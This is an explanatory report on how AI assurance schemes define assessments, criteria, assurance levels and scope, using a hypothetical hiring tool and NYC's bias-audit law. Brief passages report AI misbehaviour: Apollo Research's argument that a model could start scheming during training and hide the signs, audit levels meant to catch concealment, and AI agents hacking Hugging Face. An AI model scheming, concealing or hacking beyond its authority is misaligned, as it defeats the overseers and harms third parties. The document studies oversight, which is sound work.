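# How AI assurance frameworks specify, evidence and review assessment judgements

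## What an AI assurance assessment is, and where judgement enters it

An AI assurance assessment examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against criteria set beforehand. An assessor gathers evidence, decides whether the system or organisation meets the criteria, and reports the conclusion to people who could not easily have checked for themselves. An assurance scheme is a published set of rules for doing such assessments consistently. The rules cover the criteria, what counts as evidence, who may assess, how assessors reach a conclusion and who reviews it.

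The AI assurance industry has grown faster than its standards. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates the UK market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. It also acknowledges that technical standards for AI systems, and for the people assuring them, are still developing.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a tool that reads job applications and selects applicants for interview. The company tested the tool on 600 men and 600 women, and it selected 180 of the men and 147 of the women. An employer considering the tool wants to know whether it is fair to both men and women.

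### The parts of an assessment

The clearest breakdown of an assurance assessment comes from accounting, which lists five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, applied this list to AI in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021).

The three parties are the one responsible for the subject (here the vendor), the practitioner who examines it, and the user of the result (here the employer). "Assessor" is the neutral word for the practitioner, whatever the work is called.

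The subject has to be something people can identify and measure consistently. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for this kind of work, allows it to be a product, a process, a system, data, a claim, a person or an organisation, or a combination of these. So an assessor of the hiring tool might examine the software, the vendor's testing process, or just the claim "our tool is fair" in the vendor's brochure. The conclusion could easily differ depending on which of these the assessor examines.

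An assessment factor is the property at issue, such as fairness between groups, and a criterion is a benchmark, a checkable condition by which the assessor judges that property. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) set a demanding standard for criteria, which must be verifiable or observable conditions and must let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the evidence obtainable during the audit.

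Accountants require evidence to be both sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Evidence often meets one requirement but not the other. For example, a test on 1,200 applicants may provide enough evidence, but that evidence is nearly irrelevant if none of them resembles the people who apply to this employer.

The conclusion then states what the assessor found and how much confidence the reader may place in that finding. Accountants distinguish two levels of this confidence, limited and reasonable assurance.

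Product testers describe almost the same process in different terms. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, starts with an object and its requirements. Evidence, such as a test report, then informs a decision, which is followed by an attestation, a formal statement that the object meets the requirements. Surveillance may follow, to check whether the statement stays true. The primer adds a firm distinction between testing and attesting. A test only produces information about the object, so somebody has to decide whether a test result, such as the count of 147 women, supports an attestation such as "this tool is fair".

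People who rely on the conclusion need different things from it. CDEI says an executive needs evidence good enough to justify deploying a system, while a person affected by a decision needs to understand enough to exercise their rights. CDEI therefore treats assurance as two problems: finding out whether a system deserves trust, and communicating this to people with different levels of expertise. Solving only the communication problem leads to misplaced trust.

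### First, second and third parties

The ISO/IEC definitions distinguish assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. For the hiring tool, the assessors would be the vendor, the employer and an outside body, respectively.

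Whether an assessment is first-, second- or third-party depends on who controls it and what interest they have, not on who employs the assessor. If a vendor hires a consultant to run an internal audit under the vendor's direction, the audit is still first-party. ISO/IEC gives regulators who enforce consumer protection law as an example of the second party, because they stand in for users. Lam and colleagues, by contrast, put regulators among the independent outsiders who perform external audits.

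Writers on AI stretch "third party" in both directions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, mean by it people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would let in another department of the same vendor, which ISO/IEC would call first party. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, reserves "third-party audit" for work by journalists, independent researchers or others with no contractual relationship to the target, which would shut out any auditor working under contract to the vendor. Lam and colleagues sit in between. They accept a fee from the audited company if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest surround it, but they also require formal access to the system. So a journalist who probes the hiring tool from outside, without the vendor's help, is doing a model third-party audit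 on AI Now's usage and no audit at all on Lam's. (Several of Lam's co-authors work at BABL AI, a company that performs paid audits, and the paper draws on that experience.)

The dispute over the word reflects a real trade-off between access and credibility. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that a company assessing itself has access but lacks credibility, while outsiders tend to have credibility but lack access. CDEI similarly concluded that vendors' and buyers' business interests mean their own assurance will in many cases not be enough for justified trust. First-party work still has value. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, points out that insiders can be thorough in ways outsiders cannot, and that they leave documents for later scrutiny. Her way of grading independence is also more useful than the three labels. She asks whether the developer or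 deployer controls which systems are examined, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are released.

Lighter forms leave out some of these parts. A checklist is a list of items that someone marks as done or not done. Self-attestation is an organisation's formal statement that it meets stated requirements, with no outside check. A narrative responsible-AI report is a company's prose account of its AI principles, practices and results, under headings it chooses or answers freely. Product regulation has an accepted practice similar to self-attestation, the supplier's declaration of conformity. According to the matrix of permitted roles in StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches*, only the manufacturer or supplier makes that declaration, and manufacturers cannot certify themselves.

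### Assurance, audit, evaluation, certification

Of these words, certification has the most settled meaning. It means that an independent body attests that a product, process, person or organisation has met set requirements. Accreditation means that an authoritative body recognises that the assessors themselves are competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist there, but the UK government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

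Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation running it. They use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, recounting the applicants to see whether the tool selected 147 women is verification, while finding out how it treats applicants over fifty is evaluation, because the vendor has claimed nothing about them. In their scheme, an assessment involves evaluation, verification or both, and an audit is one systematic kind of assessment, which a qualified party does to provide assurance.

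On that account, assurance is what an audit produces. Kim and colleagues instead treat audit and assurance as different activities, which they distinguish in three ways. Audits examine outcomes, while assurance also examines the processes behind them, a distinction they took from business accounting. Audits mostly come after deployment, but assurance runs throughout the system's life. Audits are also more punitive, focusing on what is wrong and which norms the system breaks, whereas assurance is constructive and involves working with the people concerned to reduce risks.

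Other sources do not separate audit from assurance in this way. Lam and colleagues use both words in their title, and the purpose of their "criterion audit" is to give assurance of compliance. The UK government describes auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. The IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, instead distinguishes assurance from compliance, although CDEI counts compliance checking as one of the two main families of assurance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) treats AI audits simply as structured evaluations that aim to identify risks and improve transparency, with norms that are not yet well established.

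Much of the distinction between audit and assurance is only about words. Kim and colleagues say that an audit can count as one major element of assurance, and acknowledge that earlier authors used "audit" for much of what they themselves call assurance. They describe their choice of term as partly normative, because they want a word that suggests improvement and voluntary participation. The dimensions of timing and tone don't hold up well as definitions, since the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose run throughout development and deployment. The first dimension does mark a real difference, because an assessor can confirm every number in the vendor's test without asking how anyone chose the training data or whether somebody at the vendor had the authority to delay the release. But the employer can't tell from the word "audit" or "assurance" on a report's cover whether the assessor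 asked those questions.

Bogen advises starting from the purpose instead. Her example is red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. An exercise meant to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers with few restrictions, while one meant to test a single safeguard may need a few specialists and a fixed protocol, so asking for "a red team" does not specify which exercise is wanted. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), where Bogen works, uses "third-party assessment" to cover outside parties who assess, evaluate, audit or verify, without drawing fine distinctions among these activities.

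### Where the practice comes from

Some of the confusion arises because AI assurance draws on several fields. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, says AI auditors can learn from financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences. Product conformity assessment, which includes laboratory testing and safety marks, belongs on that list too.

Financial auditing supplied the three-party relationship and the idea that an independent party can vouch for what a company reports about itself. Product conformity assessment supplied the system of schemes, certificates and accreditation around the assessor. Safety engineering supplied the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Social scientists contributed an experiment that is directly relevant to the hiring tool. Researchers send out two equally good résumés, one under a white British-sounding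 name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the replies.

None of these transfers to AI without difficulty, mainly because the older fields have agreed on what to measure. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a standard can state the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test that shows whether it does, and leave the manufacturer free to choose the material. Fairness has no agreed measure comparable to pressure, and CDEI doubted in 2021 that any single concept of fairness would gain complete acceptance in all contexts.

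### Checking a rule and assessing an open-ended risk

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) draws its main distinction between compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing set of standards, while risk assurance asks an open-ended question about how the system works and what harm it might do. For example, "Did the vendor compare selection rates for men and women before release?" is a compliance question, and "Is this tool fair to the women who will apply here?" is a risk question.

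Risk assurance and compliance assurance require different amounts of judgement from the assessor. In risk assurance, the assessor decides which risks to consider and how much evidence is enough. CDEI expected larger organisations with dedicated staff to manage this more easily. In compliance assurance, standards bodies and outside service providers have already made most of those decisions. This makes the results more consistent but less able to account for the particulars of one employer's hiring. CDEI considered independence essential for compliance assurance but not strictly necessary for risk assurance, where an outsider mainly brings expertise or a fresh view.

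CDEI also described what goes wrong when people confuse the two. Some call for open-ended impact assessments to check compliance, which makes common problems burdensome to handle. Others talk about audits as though they could settle questions much larger than those in their criteria.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists risk assessment and impact assessment among its assurance mechanisms. A couple of pages later, it states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Taken strictly, this would exclude open-ended risk work from assurance, so the department probably did not mean it strictly. The statement is still partly right, because if an assessor picks the questions, the methods and the standard of success, another assessor has little to check the conclusion against.

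In practice there is a range between the two kinds, which Bogen divides into four steps. The hiring tool could go through all of them. In an exploratory inquiry, assessors consider whom the tool might harm, and how. In a structured one, they work through a set list of possible harms. In a focused one, they take a single harm, such as sex discrimination, and examine the training data and how recruiters use the tool's selections, as well as the numbers. In a specific one, they apply a single metric or requirement. Bogen finds that inquiries at the specific end are the most likely to get someone to act, but warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry.

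A technique used to assess risk can also become a way to check compliance. CDEI classified bias audits as risk assurance. Then New York City's Local Law 144 required independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion, and Lam and colleagues derived criteria from the law so that auditors could determine whether a company had complied. The open question about bias remained, but lawmakers and auditors had answered part of it in advance for everyone by deciding what the audit would cover.

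### Where judgement enters

A judgement call is a decision that the criteria and the evidence do not settle, so competent assessors could disagree. Rechecking will fix a slip, such as writing 174 for 147, but it will not settle a judgement call. Assessors make judgement calls at five points in an assessment.

The earliest judgement is the choice of criteria, which the writers of a scheme have often made before an assessment begins. Carnahan and Phelps describe a coffee pot that meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord. If the standard does not cover the heating element, the certificate is accurate, but the buyer still doesn't know whether the pot is safe. Similarly, a scheme that compares only men and women doesn't show whether a system treats disabled applicants fairly. Bogen notes that organisations can make this worse by citing an established list of harms as an excuse not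 to look for others.

Assessors then have to interpret the criteria. Suppose one requires "appropriate human oversight", and the employer's recruiters may overrule the tool but see only the applicants it selected. One assessor passes this because a human takes the final decision, while another fails it because no human looks at the rejected applications. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they interpret the criterion differently. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, tries to prevent such disagreements by insisting on binary, unambiguous rules, and Lam and colleagues want much the same. Such rules do help, but they can also weaken the requirement. An assessor can give a clear yes or no to "The recruiter can overrule a selection", but that rule requires much less than "appropriate human oversight".

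An assessor has to weigh evidence even when every document is genuine. The vendor ran the test on the hiring tool, chose the applicants for it and decided to publish the result, so the assessor has to decide how much to discount that result. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about leading AI companies rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Even a test run honestly may measure the wrong thing, and CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

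The separate results must also be combined into an overall conclusion. If the tool does well on security and documentation but poorly on fairness, the conclusion depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Lam and colleagues' definition rules that out, since a system must satisfy all the criteria to count as compliant. Kim and colleagues assess systems with a maturity matrix, a rubric of good practice for every stage from the first proposal to monitoring. Such a rubric gives a fuller picture, but the employer must still decide whether to buy the tool based on mixed findings.

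An assessment also requires someone to decide what result is good enough. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included "Is some bias acceptable?" among its questions about the standards a bias audit would need. Assessors cannot answer this by measuring the bias. If a hiring tool selects fewer women than men, whether the difference is tolerable depends on the law, what the employer's human recruiters would have done with the same applications, and how much losing an interview harms the applicant. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run the test. The range is still a judgement, but evaluators then make it without knowing whether the tool will pass.

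## Deciding what is assessed and how sure the conclusion must be

Somebody has to decide what is being assessed before anyone writes the criteria. In AI, the possible objects of assessment are easy to confuse because some contain others. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A deployed system is a model plus its settings, safeguards and surrounding software. A management system is an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for running its AI work. A whole company includes all of these, including models it has never released.

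Suppose the model in the hiring tool gives each application a score. The system also includes the cut-off above which the tool selects an applicant and the screen where recruiters see the result. The management system covers matters such as who at the vendor may delay a release. An assessor could find the model sound, the cut-off badly chosen and the release procedure excellent without contradiction.

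Publications classify the objects of assessment differently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates the model, the system and governance. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, and the firm EY instead distinguish governance assessments, conformity assessments (whether the system complies with a law or standard) and performance assessments (how accurate or non-discriminatory it is). Conformity and performance assessments can have the same object and differ only in the question, so a scheme has to state both the object and the question. ACCA and EY recommend that every assessment framework specify its objective, scope and subject matter.

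The law sometimes determines what is assessed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois act that will require large AI developers to commission independent compliance audits starting in 2028. These audits assess the developer's compliance, so a hospital couldn't learn from a clean result how a particular model behaves on its wards.

Assessors usually test the finished model, but Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants them to assess the training run too. Apollo argues that a model could begin to scheme (secretly pursue its own goals) partway through training, and that further training could then hide the signs. As MINT Research reports the argument, an assessor would also need to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs.

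### How a true finding misleads

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from only a part or a simplified version, which can happen even when the finding about the part is correct. They describe four ways this happens at companies building the most advanced AI, and most of these could also happen at the hiring vendor.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and assuming it represents the rest. AI companies keep many versions of their models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. For example, the hiring vendor's standard version might treat men and women alike, while nobody has examined a custom version trained on one supermarket chain's past hires.

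"Configuration drift" occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. If a company relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users to a different model, the audited system is no longer the one in use. Moving the hiring tool's cut-off could be enough to cause this, because a gap between men and women that is small at one cut-off can be large at another.

An assessment of a model also doesn't prove whether the system built on that model is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once it can use software tools to carry out many actions in sequence. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

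The last error concerns security. A company may guard its public service well but poorly protect its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor approved.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important object of assessment. They want lead auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. They include hardware because a large training run uses a lot of computing power, so a company that can't account for its computing may have overlooked something or be hiding it.

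The case for assessing the company is strong for dangers that could come from any system it owns, including an unreleased one. It is weaker for a buyer, because people can mistake a finding about a company for one about its product. The 2026 AI Safety Index, for instance, grades AI companies on public documents and survey responses, and Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that a strong governance score doesn't show how a model will behave in a specific deployment. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses also need their own assessments. An employer choosing a hiring tool should want the deployed system assessed, and would learn fairly little from a grade for the vendor.

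### Limited and reasonable assurance

The next decision is how sure the conclusion must be. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) allows two levels of assurance in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for accountants giving assurance on matters other than past financial information. Both levels depend on "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated (wrong by enough to matter to its users).

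For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of false reassurance to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may be higher, but the work must still raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The definition of this risk excludes the opposite error, such as wrongly failing a sound hiring tool, so neither level limits it.

IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower. Neither definition contains a number, so two limited assurance conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work. A reader therefore needs the description of the work as well as the label.

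The wording of the conclusion also differs between the two levels. A reasonable assurance conclusion is a positive opinion, which for the hiring tool might be "In our opinion, the vendor's report of its selection rates complies, in all material respects, with the criteria." A limited assurance conclusion is phrased negatively. Ciferi, an online guide to the standard, gives the usual phrase as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report does not comply.

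The strength of the negative form depends on how thoroughly the assessor looked. For limited assurance, the assessor mainly asks questions and checks whether the figures are plausible. The assessor might ask the vendor how it ran the test and compare the count of 147 women with the results for earlier versions. For reasonable assurance, the assessor would probably trace the count back to individual applications.

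Even reasonable assurance may cover less than the reader assumes. The IAASB distinguishes an attestation engagement, in which someone else measures the subject and the practitioner checks the result, from a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring. If the vendor measured its own selection rates, the opinion covers whether those figures are right, not whether the tool is fair.

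One engagement can combine reasonable and limited assurance. IAASB publishes model reports that do this, so a practitioner could give reasonable assurance on the vendor's counts and limited assurance on its account of how it trains recruiters. If the evidence doesn't support the agreed level, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion. If that isn't enough, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to decline to give one or to withdraw from the engagement.

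### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues thought that frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems within about a year of the best available, needed a longer scale. In January 2026 they proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, an auditor spends more time, has more access and accepts fewer claims without checking them. They gave their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and the last column shows what they expected at the time.

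| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some red teaming; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety documents; past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; comparing policy with practice | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
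| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; physical facilities | Hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

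At AAL-1 the auditor largely trusts what the company says. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't reveal abilities that only skilled testers could draw out, undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. The authors give an example of a conclusion from a three-week evaluation: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This resembles the accountants' negative form, and the authors concede that such an engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

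AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, so they can catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results. In the example conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for the deployment. They still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They would probably miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

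At AAL-3, an audit should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. An auditor could state that the records of computing use show no secret run above an agreed size. That conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and at least one auditor being honest and competent.

AAL-4 removes most of those assumptions too. It aims to provide the kind of confidence that arms-control treaties need, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards but did not trust each other. The example conclusion is that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that a company kept to limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them. Entirely new methods of evasion could still defeat it.

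A high assurance level doesn't imply a good result, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Regulators of sustainability reporting are taking a similar approach. According to the IAASB, most jurisdictions that are making assurance mandatory start with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance later.

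A weakness of the AAL scale is that each higher level requires both deeper work and broader coverage. AAL-1 covers one system, AAL-2 one or more systems and some company practices, and AAL-3 in principle everything the company does. A team that spent a year examining one model with full access would have no obvious place on the scale, since its work would be deeper than AAL-2 and narrower than AAL-3. The accountants' two levels avoid this problem because an accountant can give reasonable assurance about a single figure or limited assurance about a whole report.

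### Use and criticism of the scale

No assessment published in 2026 appears to state which level it meets, although Brundage and colleagues have classified some recent assessments as AAL-1.

The most likely candidate was a pilot run in August 2026 by AVERI, the institute Brundage leads. AVERI evaluated a Google model inside a secure computing environment, so that Google couldn't see the test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. AVERI gave Google a confidential report but assigned no level. The partners published the method without a score.

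The pilot also shows how easily later descriptions can overstate what was assessed. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which, as MINT Research notes, Google had described as the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family. A reader who saw only the headline claim could easily think AVERI had tested Google's best model.

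The pilot also provides some evidence about readiness. It used hardware attestation, one of the methods listed for AAL-4, in which a chip produces cryptographic proof of the code it is running. But the test fit on a single processor, the partners couldn't inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof. The very skeptical outsiders AAL-4 is meant for would object especially to Google's role.

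Direct criticism of the scale is hard to find. Critics have mostly addressed third-party assessment in general, but some of their points apply here. The Center for Democracy and Technology's (CDT) *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. An auditor could assess security and dangerous capabilities at AAL-3 without ever examining discrimination in hiring. In another September article, CDT finds little agreement about what the key risks are, and more access can't settle that disagreement.

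Krywko (2026) writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This most affects the upper assurance levels, which depend on techniques that nobody has yet used on a whole company. The expected date for AAL-2 has passed, and nobody has claimed to have done an audit at that level.

### Writing the scope down

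Before the work starts, a scope statement records the object and version being assessed, the people or cases covered, the period, the exclusions and the assurance level.

One investigation shows why the exclusions matter. In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states at the top that it covers 26 June to 13 July and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also discloses that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to MINT Research, the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Knowing this keeps readers from mistaking a careful account of what the agents did for an explanation of why they did it.

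The AALs don't suit the hiring tool, because Brundage and colleagues designed them for frontier developers, and an audit costing $300,000 would be out of proportion for most such products. The accountants' terms fit better. A usable statement might read:

> We will assess version 2.1 of the applicant-selection tool, at the vendor's default cut-off, against the scheme's criterion on selection rates for men and women. We will use the vendor's test on 600 men and 600 women who applied for customer-service jobs in the UK between January and June 2026. We will not assess other versions or cut-offs, other kinds of job, differences by age, ethnicity or disability, or what recruiters do with the selections. We will give limited assurance, based on questioning the vendor's staff and checking its figures for plausibility. We will not run the tool ourselves.

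A bad statement for the same work might be "Independent bias assessment of the vendor's hiring AI, 2026", even though nothing in it is false. Suppose the assessor finds no problem, and the vendor prints the statement in its brochure with the words "no concerns found". In 2027 an employer reads the brochure while looking for a tool to help hire warehouse staff, many of them over fifty.

The employer will probably assume that the assessor examined the version now on sale, which may be 3.0. "Hiring AI" seems to cover warehouse jobs, and "bias" seems to include age. Nothing in the brochure suggests that the result could change if the employer sets a stricter cut-off because it gets a lot of applications. "No concerns found" sounds like the outcome of a thorough search, but the assessor asked some questions and never ran the tool.

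The longer statement would prevent most of these mistakes, but a vendor could still use an exclusion to hide a bad result. A vendor that had privately tested the tool on older applicants and disliked the result could ask the assessor to leave age out, and the exclusion would look the same as one made to save money. A scheme can make this harder by requiring the statement to give the reason for each exclusion and name who asked for it.

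## Writing the criteria before the assessment begins

The scope statement for the hiring tool refers to "the scheme's criterion on selection rates for men and women", so somebody has to write that criterion. Deriving it from a general principle takes three steps, and the writer makes a choice at each.

### From a principle to a checkable condition

Most schemes start with a principle such as "AI should be fair". An assessor can't check this as it stands, because people mean different things by it. One employer might want a hiring tool to select men and women at similar rates. Another might care more that the tool doesn't reject good candidates of one sex more often than the other, or that two people with the same record get the same result.

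The first step is to turn the principle into an assessment factor by saying what should be fair, and to whom. For the hiring tool, the factor is fairness between men and women in selection for interview. This factor does not cover fairness to older applicants or what recruiters do with the list afterwards.

Next, the writer turns the factor into a criterion:

> At the default cut-off, the tool selects men and women at rates close enough to meet the scheme's pass mark.

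The writer has now chosen to compare selection rates, and the pass mark is a separate decision. A tool could select men and women at similar rates and still reject more good female candidates than good male ones.

The last step is to add sub-criteria, which name what the vendor must show. Without them, a vendor could answer the criterion with one sentence: "We compared the rates and they were close." A usable set might be:

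> The vendor must show:
>
> - which version and which cut-off it tested
> - where the applications came from, and why they resemble the ones the tool will handle in use
> - how it found out whether each applicant was a man or a woman
> - what it counts as "selected", and why
> - how many men and women it tested, and how many of each the tool selected

The vendor's existing figures satisfy only the last item.

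None of these steps follows logically from the one before, as Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) point out in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a German specification for rating AI products. The people writing a scheme therefore have to negotiate the details at each level. An employer could accept the principle of fairness and reject this criterion without contradicting itself. It is hard to have that kind of disagreement when a scheme publishes its criteria without the reasons for them.

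### Five marks of suitable criteria

Accountants test whether criteria are suitable using ISAE 3000, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, which lists five characteristics the criteria must have. The table applies them to the selection-rate criterion above, with its sub-criteria, and to a bad criterion: "The vendor takes bias seriously, and the people who use the tool feel that it is fair."

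| Characteristic | Meaning | Selection rates | "Takes bias seriously" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users decide | An employer can use it to choose between tools | An employer learns about attitudes, and little about whom the tool rejects |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could reasonably change users' decisions | Partly met: age, ethnicity and disability are missing | No groups or harms are named, so nobody can tell what is missing |
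| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Two assessors with the same records will get the same rates | The answer depends on whom the assessor happens to interview |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Mostly met, if the vendor can justify its choice of applications | Recruiters use the tool, so rejected applicants have no say |
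| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | An employer can read and compare two rates | Everyone understands the words, but not in the same way |

The bad criterion would fail even without the table because it contains both a vague description of expectations and a judgement of an individual's experiences, and IAASB states that neither is a suitable criterion.

The good criterion also falls short, on completeness. The standard partially remedies this by allowing a practitioner to give assurance on a single aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect. The report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the whole subject. The practitioner should also consider whether the organisation is leaving out parts with less favourable results.

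The characteristics can conflict. For example, the criterion "The vendor has a written fairness policy" is reliable, neutral and easy to understand, but nearly irrelevant to whether the tool is fair. ISAE 3000 leaves the relative importance of the five characteristics to professional judgement, so it can't by itself stop a scheme from adopting many criteria like this one.

A criterion's reliability depends on the assessors as well as on its wording. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, expects consistent results from "similarly qualified practitioners" in its restatement of the five characteristics. Accountants share a qualification and AI assessors mostly don't, so a criterion that worked well among accountants might produce inconsistent results among AI assessors.

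Readers also need to see the criteria. If the employer reads in the vendor's brochure that the tool "met all fairness criteria" but the criteria are secret, the employer has learned almost nothing. The standard allows several ways of making criteria available, such as publishing them or printing them in the report. It also allows criteria that everyone already understands, such as measuring time in hours and minutes.

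A practitioner has to check all this before taking the job, and must normally decline it if the criteria are unsuitable and nobody will change them. If the practitioner discovers the problem after taking the job, the options are much the same as when the evidence is inadequate.

Practitioners may presume that criteria set out in law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. They may presume the same of criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if those criteria are relevant to what users need to know. New York's law on hiring tools shows how permissive this presumption can be.

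### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues worked through every step from a law to detailed sub-criteria, for hiring tools much like the one in the example. In their method, which they call a "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor evaluates an algorithmic system against criteria to determine whether it meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law or standard.

Four features distinguish this kind of audit. The criteria are standardised and public. The audit only measures compliance with the chosen framework or gives assurance against it. The auditors have standard training and accreditation. The results are made public, at least in a restricted form. The training requirement was largely an aspiration in 2024, when, according to the paper, auditors mostly learned on the job.

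The audit has five stages. First, the auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, and then publishes a report showing whether the company met each criterion. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed. In the version Lam and colleagues develop, the auditor checks testing done by the company.

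Their worked example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021. The final rule took effect in July 2023 and defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". At a minimum, the auditor must assess the tool's disparate impact, meaning how much less often it favours people of some races, ethnicities or sexes than others. This is the only analysis the law explicitly requires.

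Lam and colleagues based their criteria on the text of the law and their own experience of testing systems for bias. They wrote 14 criteria and 38 sub-criteria, in three groups.

A company makes many decisions before it can report a disparate impact ratio, and the paper turns these into eight criteria. The company must define the tool, describe the data, and say which demographic groups it can compare. It must define what counts as a good outcome, choose a metric, and identify the favoured and disfavoured groups. Then it must disclose the ratios and test whether the differences are statistically significant.

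The sub-criteria cover each decision in more detail. For example, a company that uses specially collected test data must justify not using records of real applicants, and show that it had too few of those records for a statistically significant analysis. It must also disclose the demographic categories it left out.

The most useful sub-criterion is probably the one on the "positive outcome", the result that the company counts as good for the applicant. The company has to justify its choice, and an auditor with the right expertise then judges whether another measure, such as interview rates or hiring rates, would have been more appropriate. The hiring tool's vendor counts an applicant as successful when the tool selects them, but it could have counted applicants whom a recruiter invited, or those who got the job.

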